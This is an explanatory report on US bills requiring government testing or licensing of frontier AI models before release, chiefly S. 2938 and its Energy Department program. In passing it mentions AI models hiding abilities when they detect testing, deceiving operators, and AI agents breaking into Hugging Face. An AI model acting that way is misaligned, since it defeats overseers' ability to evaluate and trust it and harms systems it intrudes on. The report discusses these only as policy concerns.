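# Requiring government permission before frontier AI models are released

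## What permission before release means

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. As of December 2026, no US federal statute requires a company to get permission before selling one. Several members of Congress have proposed bills to change that. Some would require the company to give the model to government testers before selling it, and the strictest would require it to keep the model off the market until an official approved it.

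Release means giving people outside the company access to the model. The bills mostly use the word "deploy" instead. The company can sell the model, run it as an online service, or publish its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Once the weights are public, anyone can keep a copy, so a company cannot take an open-weight model back.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, gave three reasons to check models before release instead of punishing harm afterward. Dangerous abilities can appear in a model without its developers expecting or noticing them. Developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once the public has it. And a model can spread so fast that people get around its safeguards. The paper listed licensing as one of several options, and warned against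 both stifling innovation and moving too slowly.

### From training to general release

A frontier model reaches the public in steps. During training, thousands of chips spend weeks or months adjusting the model's weights until it predicts text well, and further rounds teach it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Then the developer's own staff start using it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how different this internal use can be from anything a customer sees. Companies often keep "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and they can let a model read private code or launch training runs. More and more of this work is AI research itself, and outsiders have little oversight of it, as Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

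After internal use, the developer may offer a limited preview to a small number of vetted outside organizations. Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, when the model's ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities was alarming the White House, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS. General release, if it happens, comes last.

Lawmakers could attach a rule to any of these steps. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation on November 30, 2026 that covers most of them. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists the outline's main points: risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent testing with government authority to block, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor.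 Rules can also apply after release, for instance when a developer substantially modifies a model already on sale.

Most existing rules apply at the moment of release. Kwon and Casper trace this to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that development ends before sale begins and that the risk comes from customers. They think this assumption fits AI badly, because a company can keep its best model in-house and use it to speed up the next one. S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would start earlier in part. Its duty to take part in testing, backed by fines, could bind a developer that has only begun a training run. Its ban on deployment would apply only when a model left the developer's custody, because that is how the bill defines "deploy." By contrast, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal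 use, found that most definitions of "deploy" it examined could cover more than public or commercial release.

Better wording would still leave the question of when to examine an internal model. A release has a date, but staff can retrain an internal model and change what it is connected to every week, so no day is an obvious choice.

### Five kinds of rule

The quickest way to tell the rules apart is to ask what happens to a company with a finished model if the agency in charge does nothing, perhaps because it has a backlog, and what happens if the agency's testers find a serious problem.

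| Kind of rule | The agency does nothing | Testers find a serious danger |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | The company may release | The company may still release |
| Participation requirement | The company may release once it has met its duty to take part | The company may still release |
| Review with a deadline and deemed approval | The company waits until the deadline, then may release | The company must usually fix the problem first |
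| Blocking power | The company may release | Officials may stop the release or withdraw the model |
| Approval requirement | The company waits, with no end date | Officials refuse approval |

The federal government currently relies on voluntary testing. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "other trusted partners." A clause in the order bars interpreting it as authority for any mandatory license or preclearance. The Congressional Research Service noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that major developers may decline to participate, the criteria may cover too few models, and 30 days may be too short to find problems.

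A participation requirement makes testing mandatory. The developer must submit its model and give the testers what they need, but it may then release the model whatever the results, as under S. 2938. Officials learn about the model before its release. If they object to it, they have to persuade the company or use a power in another law.

A review with a deadline limits how long the company has to wait. The clearest example is the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on November 10, 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to examine a model for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take 30 more. The developer would generally have to carry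 out the agency's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. Lawyers call this deemed approval. The law treats the agency's silence as consent, so the agency, rather than the company, bears the consequences of a slow review.

Under a blocking power, a company can release a model unless officials step in. In the version of the FRONTIER Act that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill from July, would apply after release. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that companies would report serious incidents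 within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown.

An approval requirement, or licensing, makes it unlawful to release a model until an agency approves it, as in Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. An official can then delay a release without having to prove anything or even reply to the developer.

This list ranks the types from weak to strong by how much power the government has to refuse, not by how much they slow companies down. A blocking power that officials use once in five years may delay developers less than a compulsory 30-day review of every model. Real bills also mix the types. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would give the commerce secretary a blocking power, place government evaluators inside companies and have them test models before internal use (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

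When developers wait for official consent that no law requires, the result is de facto licensing. In June 2026, the administration asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### Licensing a model and licensing a company

Government approval takes several forms in older industries. A drug company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed the trial results and found the drug safe and effective. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an aircraft's design after ground and flight tests, and then certifies each aircraft built to that design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the construction and operation of each nuclear power plant.

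In all three cases, the regulator is involved before the day of sale. Drug companies must send the FDA their trial protocols before testing begins, and the NRC keeps inspectors at working nuclear plants. Kwon and Casper compare AI regulation to both. An AI rule that begins at release copies the approval step but leaves out most of the oversight around it.

These are mostly licenses for a product or a plant. A government can also license the firm, as it does with banks. The FAA does both, so an airline needs its own certificate as well as those for its aircraft. For AI, a model license is needed for each major release, whereas a company license covers how the firm behaves between releases, including during training and internal use. Losing a company license can end the whole business, not just the sale of one product.

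Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act is the main company-license proposal. She released it as a framework on October 1, 2026, and has not introduced it as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters, while smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. Jayapal also wants federal approval of high-risk systems before release, so her plan would license both the company and the model.

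The word "license" can also mislead in these debates when it refers to permission for auditors. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary of commerce would license independent organizations to assess AI companies. A developer would not need one of these licenses to release anything.

### What 10^26 operations measures

Every rule must define which models it covers, and many bills do this by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (roughly, single additions or multiplications) that chips carry out while training the model. The usual threshold is 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second, about the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, would take about 3,200 years to reach it. A hundred thousand of them would take eleven and a half days at full speed, and longer in practice, because chips in a large training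 run spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Epoch AI, in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its records above that threshold. In May 2025, it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with a range of about 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Despite this uncertainty, it is clear enough that a fixed threshold that covered only the very largest models when Hawley and Blumenthal wrote it into their bill will cover many more within a few years unless someone raises it.

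Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for a model's ability. This is reasonable, since models tend to score better on tests when developers use more compute to build them, and a developer can know the figure before any testing. But Anderljung and colleagues cautioned that better data or a new algorithm can also produce a leading model. Counting compute is also complicated, because the July FRONTIER Act, as summarized by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), adds the compute of any later substantial modification to that of the original training run. A model could therefore start below the threshold and cross it afterward.

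There are other ways to decide which models a rule covers. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Under Trump's order, officials rely on a classified test of a model's hacking ability. A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger people worry about, but someone has to run it before anybody knows whether the rule applies.

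### The agencies

The Department of Energy would run the testing program under S. 2938. The department also looks after the country's nuclear weapons, which are designed at two of its 17 national laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. It therefore has scientists with security clearances and long experience of classified testing. Hawley and Blumenthal did not include the laboratories in the bill and left the program's staffing to the energy secretary.

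The Commerce Department already tests frontier models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it. According to CSIS, CAISI has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before public release. These agreements do not let CAISI hold a model back. The MONITOR, SAFE AI and revised FRONTIER proposals would all put a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department.

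The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. Its director decides which models Trump's voluntary order covers, and the agency would review models under Gottheimer's bill. Gottheimer argues that private testing organizations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government agency.

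### Where matters stand in December 2026

No federal law requires approval before release, and Congress has several bills but no consensus on which ideas should survive, as AP reported on December 4 in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Trump opposes mandatory rules and prefers industry "self-policing." In September he signed a voluntary accord with the heads of the leading companies that he calls "morally binding," as quoted in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that have not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them.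 Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require eleven Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Of the MONITOR, SAFE AI and revised FRONTIER proposals, only SAFE AI has a Republican sponsor so far, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah.

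## What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would do

Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced S. 2938 on September 29, 2025. According to the second of its five short sections, the bill is meant to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" so that later regulation rests on tests of real models. Most of the disagreement over the bill is about whether it would do more than gather this evidence.

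### Which models and which companies

The bill applies to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. The energy secretary may propose a different definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it, which requires the same process as passing a new law.

A covered developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce, which covers nearly all business use. Anyone who takes steps to start a training run is also covered. Unlike some later proposals, the bill has no minimum company size. Anthropic's framework of June 2026, as described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. Under S. 2938,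 a ten-person start-up that downloads a very large open-weight model and substantially retrains it would have the same duties as OpenAI. The sponsors did not define "substantially."

The bill's definition of "deploy" explicitly includes open-source release. It has no exception for small previews, so Anthropic's limited offering of Mythos in spring 2026 would have counted as deployment. Under a strict reading, giving an outside safety organization access to an unreleased model might count too, though a lawyer could argue that a safety test is not "use in commerce."

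### Duties, tests and deadlines

Section 4 requires every covered developer to "participate in the program" and give the secretary, on request, whatever material the program needs. The material may include the model's code, training data and weights, details of its training and architecture, and its "interface engine," probably a slip for "inference engine," the software that runs a finished model. Nobody may deploy a covered system without complying with these duties. Violating either the duties or the ban carries a penalty of at least $1 million per day, with no maximum.

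The department would have 90 days from enactment to open the program, but Section 4 has no start date, so the duties and the ban would apply as soon as the bill became law. For up to three months, developers would have to take part in a program that might not exist yet. A court would presumably excuse them, but a company planning a launch in those months would want more certainty.

The program would run standardized and classified tests to estimate how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident." Its testers would have to attack a model's safeguards at least as hard as they expect real-world users to. Outside organizations would also carry out classified assessments where feasible. The list of incidents includes familiar national security concerns, such as weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and AI systems that deceive their operators. It also includes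 "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets," which is hard to test for in a laboratory. Another item, "loss of control," is broad enough to cover any system that behaves contrary to its operator's instructions, so a customer-service bot that offers a refund against company policy would technically qualify.

The program would give each participating developer a formal report on the risks the testers evaluated. It would also draw up recommended containment protocols and contingency plans.

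Within 360 days of enactment, the secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically. If the program opened on day 90, the first plan could draw on at most 270 days of testing, minus the time needed to write it.

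The clause that drew the most attention concerns artificial superintelligence, which the bill defines as AI that can work on its own for long stretches, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. If such a system seemed likely to arise, the program would have to draw up options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization." The bill does not authorize the government to take over a company, which would need a separate legal basis. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

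### Taking part is enough

Under S. 2938, a developer must have taken part in the program to release a model lawfully. The bill sets no pass mark and gives the secretary no power to refuse a release because of a test result. It has no appeal procedure, as there would be no refusals to appeal. It also sets no deadline for finishing a review, but this matters less because no clause makes the developer wait for the results.

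The bill also provides no new funding, as Coyle (2025) pointed out in *Review*, a commentary by a blogger who follows security legislation. Coyle found no limit on the department sharing what it collects, either on its own initiative or in response to a Freedom of Information Act request. General law still protects trade secrets, and that act exempts them, but the bill adds no further protection for what may be a company's most valuable files.

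Several press accounts made the bill sound much stronger than it is. The bill contains no safety criteria and gives no official the job of granting clearance. Yet Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* said a model would first have to meet "required safety criteria," with fines for every day it operated "without government clearance." *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), in the libertarian magazine Reason, described "testing and approval before deployment," and Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* referred to "pre-market approvals." Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*, the first report of the bill, was closer, saying developers "could not deploy until complying with its requirements."

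There is some basis for reading the bill as an approval requirement. Its list of materials is open-ended, and the secretary can make any number of requests at any time. If the department asked for a model's entire training data three days before launch, releasing the model would be illegal until the developer delivered it. The bill also has no procedure for a developer to establish that it has complied. With at least $1 million a day at stake, a careful company lawyer would ask the department for written confirmation before every launch, and the department would have no deadline for replying, which would amount to de facto licensing. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI," as quoted in Reason, and in this scenario his description would be close to accurate.

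The secretary could request only material "necessary to carry out the program," and a developer could ask a court to decide whether a request met that standard. Disliking a test result would not be a lawful ground for holding a model back. So the bill only requires developers to participate in the program, though an unfriendly official could use that requirement to delay a release. Most of that risk would go away if the bill set a cutoff date for requests before a launch and treated a developer who had answered them as in compliance.

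Coyle made a different argument for the stronger reading. He accepted that the bill gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but he called it a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was "certain to morph into an active regulatory effort," partly because no clause forbids one. This seems weaker to me than the point about requests, since an agency needs a grant of power before it can regulate, even if no clause forbids it. The licensing recommendations would go to Congress, which would have to pass another law. Still, opponents of licensing have good reason to notice that the bill requires a plan for it.

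### One developer that refuses and one that scores badly

A company that released a covered model and then refused for 90 days to hand over the weights would face a minimum fine of $90 million. The bill does not settle whether the government could fine the company separately for keeping the model on sale while out of compliance. If it could, the minimum would be $180 million.

The burden of the fine depends on the company's revenue. A developer earning $500 million a year, the minimum in Anthropic's framework, takes in about $123 million in 90 days, so the smaller fine of $90 million would consume nearly three-quarters of that. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has annual revenue upward of $350 billion and takes in $90 million in a little over two hours. The minimum rate comes to $365 million for a full year, and it is doubtful that this is enough "to bite even the sector's largest companies,"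 as Biometric Update judged. A large developer that thought its weights were likely to be stolen from a government computer might reasonably prefer to pay. A court could impose more than the minimum, but the bill gives no guidance on when it should, and it gives the department no way to order the model offline.

A company that does everything the department asks could still release a dangerous model. For example, testers might report on day 120 after enactment that its model gives useful help with a biological weapon and hides its abilities when it detects a test. Because the company complied, it would owe no fine. It could release the model the next morning, or it may have already done so weeks earlier, during testing.

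Officials could urge the company to adopt the recommended containment measures, alert an agency with powers under another law, or go to Congress. The plan due on day 360 would have to summarize the test results, but that is 240 days after the report, and nothing requires the department to tell Congress sooner. Because the bill has no confidentiality rule, the department might also threaten to publish any findings that weren't classified. The report could matter later in court as evidence that the company knew of the danger, especially if Congress passed the separate liability bill that Hawley proposed in 2026.

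### How well the 10^26 line works

Developers often keep their training compute private, so any list of current models above 10^26 operations is partly guesswork. Grok-3 is above that threshold, and the latest flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google very likely are too. But S. 2938 does not require companies to report their compute or register training runs, so the department would have to learn from the developer or another source that a model was covered.

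The bill covers only systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that becomes less effective as training methods improve. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, a model that took 9 × 10^26 operations in the first year could be matched two years later with 10^26, and the bill would not cover the second model. Biometric Update raised the same concern and suggested that it explains why the secretary can propose a new definition. That remedy is slow because it requires a joint resolution.

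Distillation creates a more immediate gap. A developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability using a fraction of the compute. A company could use 5 × 10^26 operations to train the large model, keep it in-house, which is not deployment, and sell a distilled version trained with 10^25. The distilled version is probably not an "advanced" system, unless a court decided to add the large model's compute to its total. The department might still be able to demand information about the large model, because the company owns it, but the ban on deployment would not apply to the model customers use.

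The threshold also excludes compute used after training, although the bill's definition of "computing power" includes the resources used to run a model. Many models now give better answers when they spend longer working on a problem.

The threshold can also cover too much. A start-up that retrains a huge open-weight model is covered from the first day, while the seller of a more capable distilled model may not be. Applying the rule to companies would fix part of this, since any firm that had trained one model above the threshold would have to submit everything it released. A revenue floor could then exempt small firms.

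Despite these problems, lawmakers keep choosing the same threshold of $500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) notes that it appears in both the July FRONTIER Act and a Utah bill, HB 286, which died in the state senate after the White House opposed it. HB 286 put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least that much.

### The Department of Energy as examiner

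Neither senator explained the choice of the Energy Department in his statement in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Josh Hawley's office. Hawley talked about risks growing "unchecked and underreported," and Blumenthal talked about companies that had rushed unsafe products to market.

Other lawmakers had already made a case for the department. According to the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, the department's national laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and its program for maintaining nuclear weapons without test explosions gives it powerful classified computers. Senator Joe Manchin, a sponsor of the bill, argued that using these laboratories "instead of starting from scratch" would save taxpayers money and let the government move quickly, according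 to FedScoop's *Energy Department's national labs get AI boost in bipartisan Senate bill*. The bill also told the energy secretary to develop a taxonomy of AI safety and security risks, including threats to nuclear weapons systems and critical infrastructure. Few organizations are likely to be better prepared than these laboratories to run the weapons-related parts of the Hawley–Blumenthal tests.

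The fullest case against the department is the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026). It addresses a later draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, that contains the same evaluation program. The think tank's first objection is that the program would duplicate CAISI, which already has relationships with the main developers and the national laboratories. It also thinks that setting up a new program in 90 days with no new money is unrealistic.

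The think tank also objects on security grounds. Model weights can represent billions of dollars of research in a file that fits on a thumb drive, and rival governments would like to steal them. The department suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014. Russian intelligence got into its business networks in the SolarWinds breach of 2020. In July 2025, foreign hackers broke into the Kansas City campus that makes roughly 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons.

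These breaches are a serious but not conclusive warning. The SolarWinds hackers reached business networks, but the Hawley–Blumenthal program could keep weights on classified systems, or test a model on the developer's own servers without holding a copy. The bill neither requires nor rules out these arrangements. Developers have security failures too, as the think tank concedes, but a second copy still gives thieves another target. The foundation also opposes mandatory testing by any agency, so moving the program to Commerce would not satisfy it.

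Lack of funding looks like the more serious problem. The laboratories' staff and computers are already committed to other work, and 90 days is very little time to reassign them without a budget. Weapons scientists are well placed to judge whether a model could help someone build a bomb, but the bill also requires them to assess labor markets and civil liberties, which they have no special knowledge of.

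Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would write the Commerce Department's CAISI into law and set up the Energy Department program beside it, according to her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The main bills of late 2026 relied on Commerce alone.

### Supporters and critics

When the bill was introduced, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it "a welcome show of bipartisan support" for rules to protect the public (MacKenzie, *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*). By September 2026, the group had joined other organizations in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and examination of models before both internal and external deployment (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). S. 2938 would not fully provide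 any of these.

Supporters who worry most about superintelligence also saw gaps in the bill. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger of losing control of advanced AI, published one author's personal assessment. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) praises the requirement that companies disclose information before deployment, the focus on catastrophic risks, and even the mention of nationalization. But it calls for disclosure before training and before internal use, and for a plan for superintelligence projects in other countries. The department could arguably already ask for information once a training run starts, because starting one makes a company a covered developer. It would have to know about the run first, though, and developers have no duty to announce one.

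Others doubted that testing before release could be enough. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update on testing in general, wanted it paired with reports of harmful incidents after release. S. 2938 would have the department study how likely incidents are, but would not require companies to report those that happen.

Reason argued that the bill would take time and money away from keeping the United States ahead in AI. Hawley thought such fears were exaggerated. "It's pretty modest, our bill is, honestly," he said in spring 2026, in an interview for Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. He wanted to make sure the government was tracking the national security risks. His description is fair for the powers the bill grants, but less so for the files companies would have to surrender.

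### Fourteen months in committee

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas. In the spring of 2026, Raw Story reported that Cruz's top priority was preemption, meaning a federal law that would override state AI laws. In March, Blackburn, who chairs one of the committee's subcommittees, signed on as a cosponsor. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), she might have enough influence to get the bill considered, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

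The sponsors tried again after a summer of alarming incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and code. Hawley opened an investigation in September, according to Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. That same week, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety. Days later, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, arguing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Solender (2026) first reported the letter in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

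The timing was poor because House Speaker Mike Johnson had signaled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that ran past Election Day, and Trump had dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a "hoax." Cruz and the Senate majority leader, John Thune, were meanwhile negotiating a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), that bill would let the commerce secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. The negotiators were also discussing a role for federal courts when the government wanted to block a model. That would have gone further than S. 2938 and bypassed the Energy Department.

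Hawley then turned to liability. On September 30, he chaired a hearing on rogue AI agents, where Blumenthal mocked the White House's "morally binding" pledge, saying companies could simply stop being "morally bound" (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). The next day, Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and users liable in court for hacking by their agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's latest AI bill has no testing program, so it could at most supplement S. 2938.

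S. 2938 will expire with the current Congress in early January 2027. Blumenthal and Hawley could reintroduce it in the next Congress, when Blumenthal will be in the majority, Hawley will be in the minority, and Cruz will no longer chair the Commerce Committee. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's top Democrat, is likely to replace Cruz. She has cosponsored a bill to make CAISI permanent by law, so she may well ask why the Energy Department should do the testing.

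## The case for approval before release

Under S. 2938, a developer could release a model even after government testers reported that it helps people make biological weapons. Supporters of licensing think no company should have that choice. They want an official to review the evidence and approve each new frontier model before its release, as the United States already requires for new drugs.

### Why supporters want a yes first

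Releasing a model can do permanent harm, and the risk is clearest with open-weight models. When a company runs a model on its own servers and learns that criminals are using it to attack hospitals, it can close their accounts or take the model offline. A company that has published the weights can do neither. Users can also retrain a downloaded copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests, often at little cost. Models kept on company servers carry some of the same risk, since thieves might copy the weights, and a virus designed with a model's help would keep spreading after the company switched the model off.

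Supporters add that the developer knows far more about the model than the people it might hurt. Its staff have watched the model during training and have test results they may never publish. The gap may be growing. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee, and that it is getting harder to understand why they act as they do. Her institute wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, which a government could require without licensing models.

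Developers' better knowledge of the risks is, on its own, a doubtful reason for licensing. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell counted such knowledge in favor of liability, because a company that understands the risk can decide how careful to be and be made to pay if it decides badly. He thought regulation worked better when the harm could exceed what the company could pay, or when victims were unlikely to sue successfully. Both conditions plausibly hold for frontier AI.

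If a release carries a 1-in-500 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $2 billion. If courts could collect at most $100 billion from the developer, its expected loss is $200 million, so a company that stood to earn an extra $300 million by launching a month early would go ahead. A high market value doesn't help much, because most of a leading AI company's value consists of profits that investors expect in the future, and those would disappear after a catastrophe, when victims needed the money. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap between the expected harm and the developer's expected loss, but no insurer is likely to write a trillion-dollar policy.

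Competition also pushes companies to rush. Two developers might both prefer that each test for an extra month, but a company that did so alone would lose customers to the other. Senator Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, called this a "collective action problem" in October, according to MeriTalk, and said it makes voluntary restraint hard to sustain. A legal requirement removes this disadvantage because the rival has to wait too, but it only works on rivals within reach of American law. A US license requirement could keep a Chinese developer from selling to American companies, but it couldn't stop it from publishing weights at home.

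Licensing also changes who has to produce the evidence. Under most product law, the government must show that something is dangerous before it can act, whereas a licensing law requires the company to supply evidence before it can sell. The history of drug regulation suggests that this matters a great deal. From 1938, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days, an early form of deemed approval. In the early 1960s, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly declaring its application incomplete, while the sedative caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Manufacturers had little reason to find out whether their drugs worked until 1962, when Congress made them prove it and wait for the agency's actual approval. The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had let through since 1938. By 1984 it had dealt with about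 3,400 products, of which roughly three in ten had not been shown to work.

Drug companies could at least run a trial with a measurable outcome, and whether AI testers have anything as dependable is a separate dispute.

Popular comparisons with other products are often looser. In a Senate speech on December 2, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, said that an unsafe toy would cause an uproar and that a health department would close a restaurant whose food made people sick, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). But an accredited laboratory has to test a toy before it goes on sale, and no official has to approve it. A restaurant needs a permit to open, and inspectors can shut it, but it can change its menu without permission. Sanders's examples are good arguments for mandatory testing, company licenses and blocking power, but weaker ones for approving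 every new model.

### When holding a model back pays

Supporters' reasons come down to a comparison. Holding a model for review is worth it when:

probability that the model is dangerous × chance that the review catches the danger × harm avoided > cost of the delay

Suppose, for illustration, that an open-weight model has a 1-in-500 chance of enabling a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that testers would catch the danger half the time. Reviewing the model before release would then prevent $1 billion in losses on average. If each day of delay costs the public $20 million, a 30-day review costs $600 million and is worth doing. It would no longer be worth doing if it took more than 50 days, or if testers caught less than 30 percent of dangerous models in a 30-day review.

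The cost of delay in this comparison includes only the extra waiting that review causes. If the developer hands over the model 20 days before its own launch date, a 30-day review delays the launch by 10 days and costs $200 million instead of $600 million. The chance of catching the danger should include only cases that the company's own testers, or a cheaper rule, would have missed. And if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, holding this one for a month prevents only about a month of harm.

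The comparison also leaves out false alarms. Suppose officials wrongly hold some safe models for another 90 days, at a cost of $1.8 billion each time. If they do this to one safe model in 50, the average cost of a review rises by about $36 million, which barely affects the result. If they do it to one in four, the average cost rises by about $450 million, and the review costs slightly more than it saves. An overcautious licensing agency could therefore do more harm than good even if the danger is real.

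The largest disagreement is over the probability. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said last year that there is a 1-in-4 chance of AI's future going "really, really badly," as AP reported. That figure covers AI as a whole. Spread evenly over 50 major releases, it comes to about 0.6 percent per release, and at that risk the review in the example would save $2.9 billion. This estimate favors licensing, because some of the bad futures Amodei has in mind would come from internal use or from governments. If his figure is a hundred times too high, the risk is about 1 in 20,000 per release, and the same review would save $25 million, far less than it costs.

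The harm figure is just as open to dispute. Anyone who thinks a model could kill billions of people will put the harm far above $1 trillion, and then even a tiny probability of it justifies a long delay. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told AP that the race to superintelligence was "comparable to playing Russian roulette." Opponents distrust this kind of arithmetic because a large enough imagined harm can justify any rule. The formula can't settle how large the harm could be, but it shows that people who agree about tests and delays can still reach opposite conclusions about licensing.

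### From Altman's testimony to *Certified Safe*

Congress heard proposals to license AI within months of ChatGPT's launch. Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the government on security, told senators in 2023 that the country needed a licensing regime for large models and limits on sharing them openly. In May of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a new agency that would license AI projects above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licenses. He was speaking to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee chaired by Blumenthal, with Hawley as its senior Republican. Microsoft endorsed licensing for highly capable models the same month.

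*Frontier AI Regulation*, the white paper by Anderljung and colleagues, followed in July. It proposed safety standards, including risk assessment before release, monitoring after it, and outside scrutiny. It also suggested requiring licenses only for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate.

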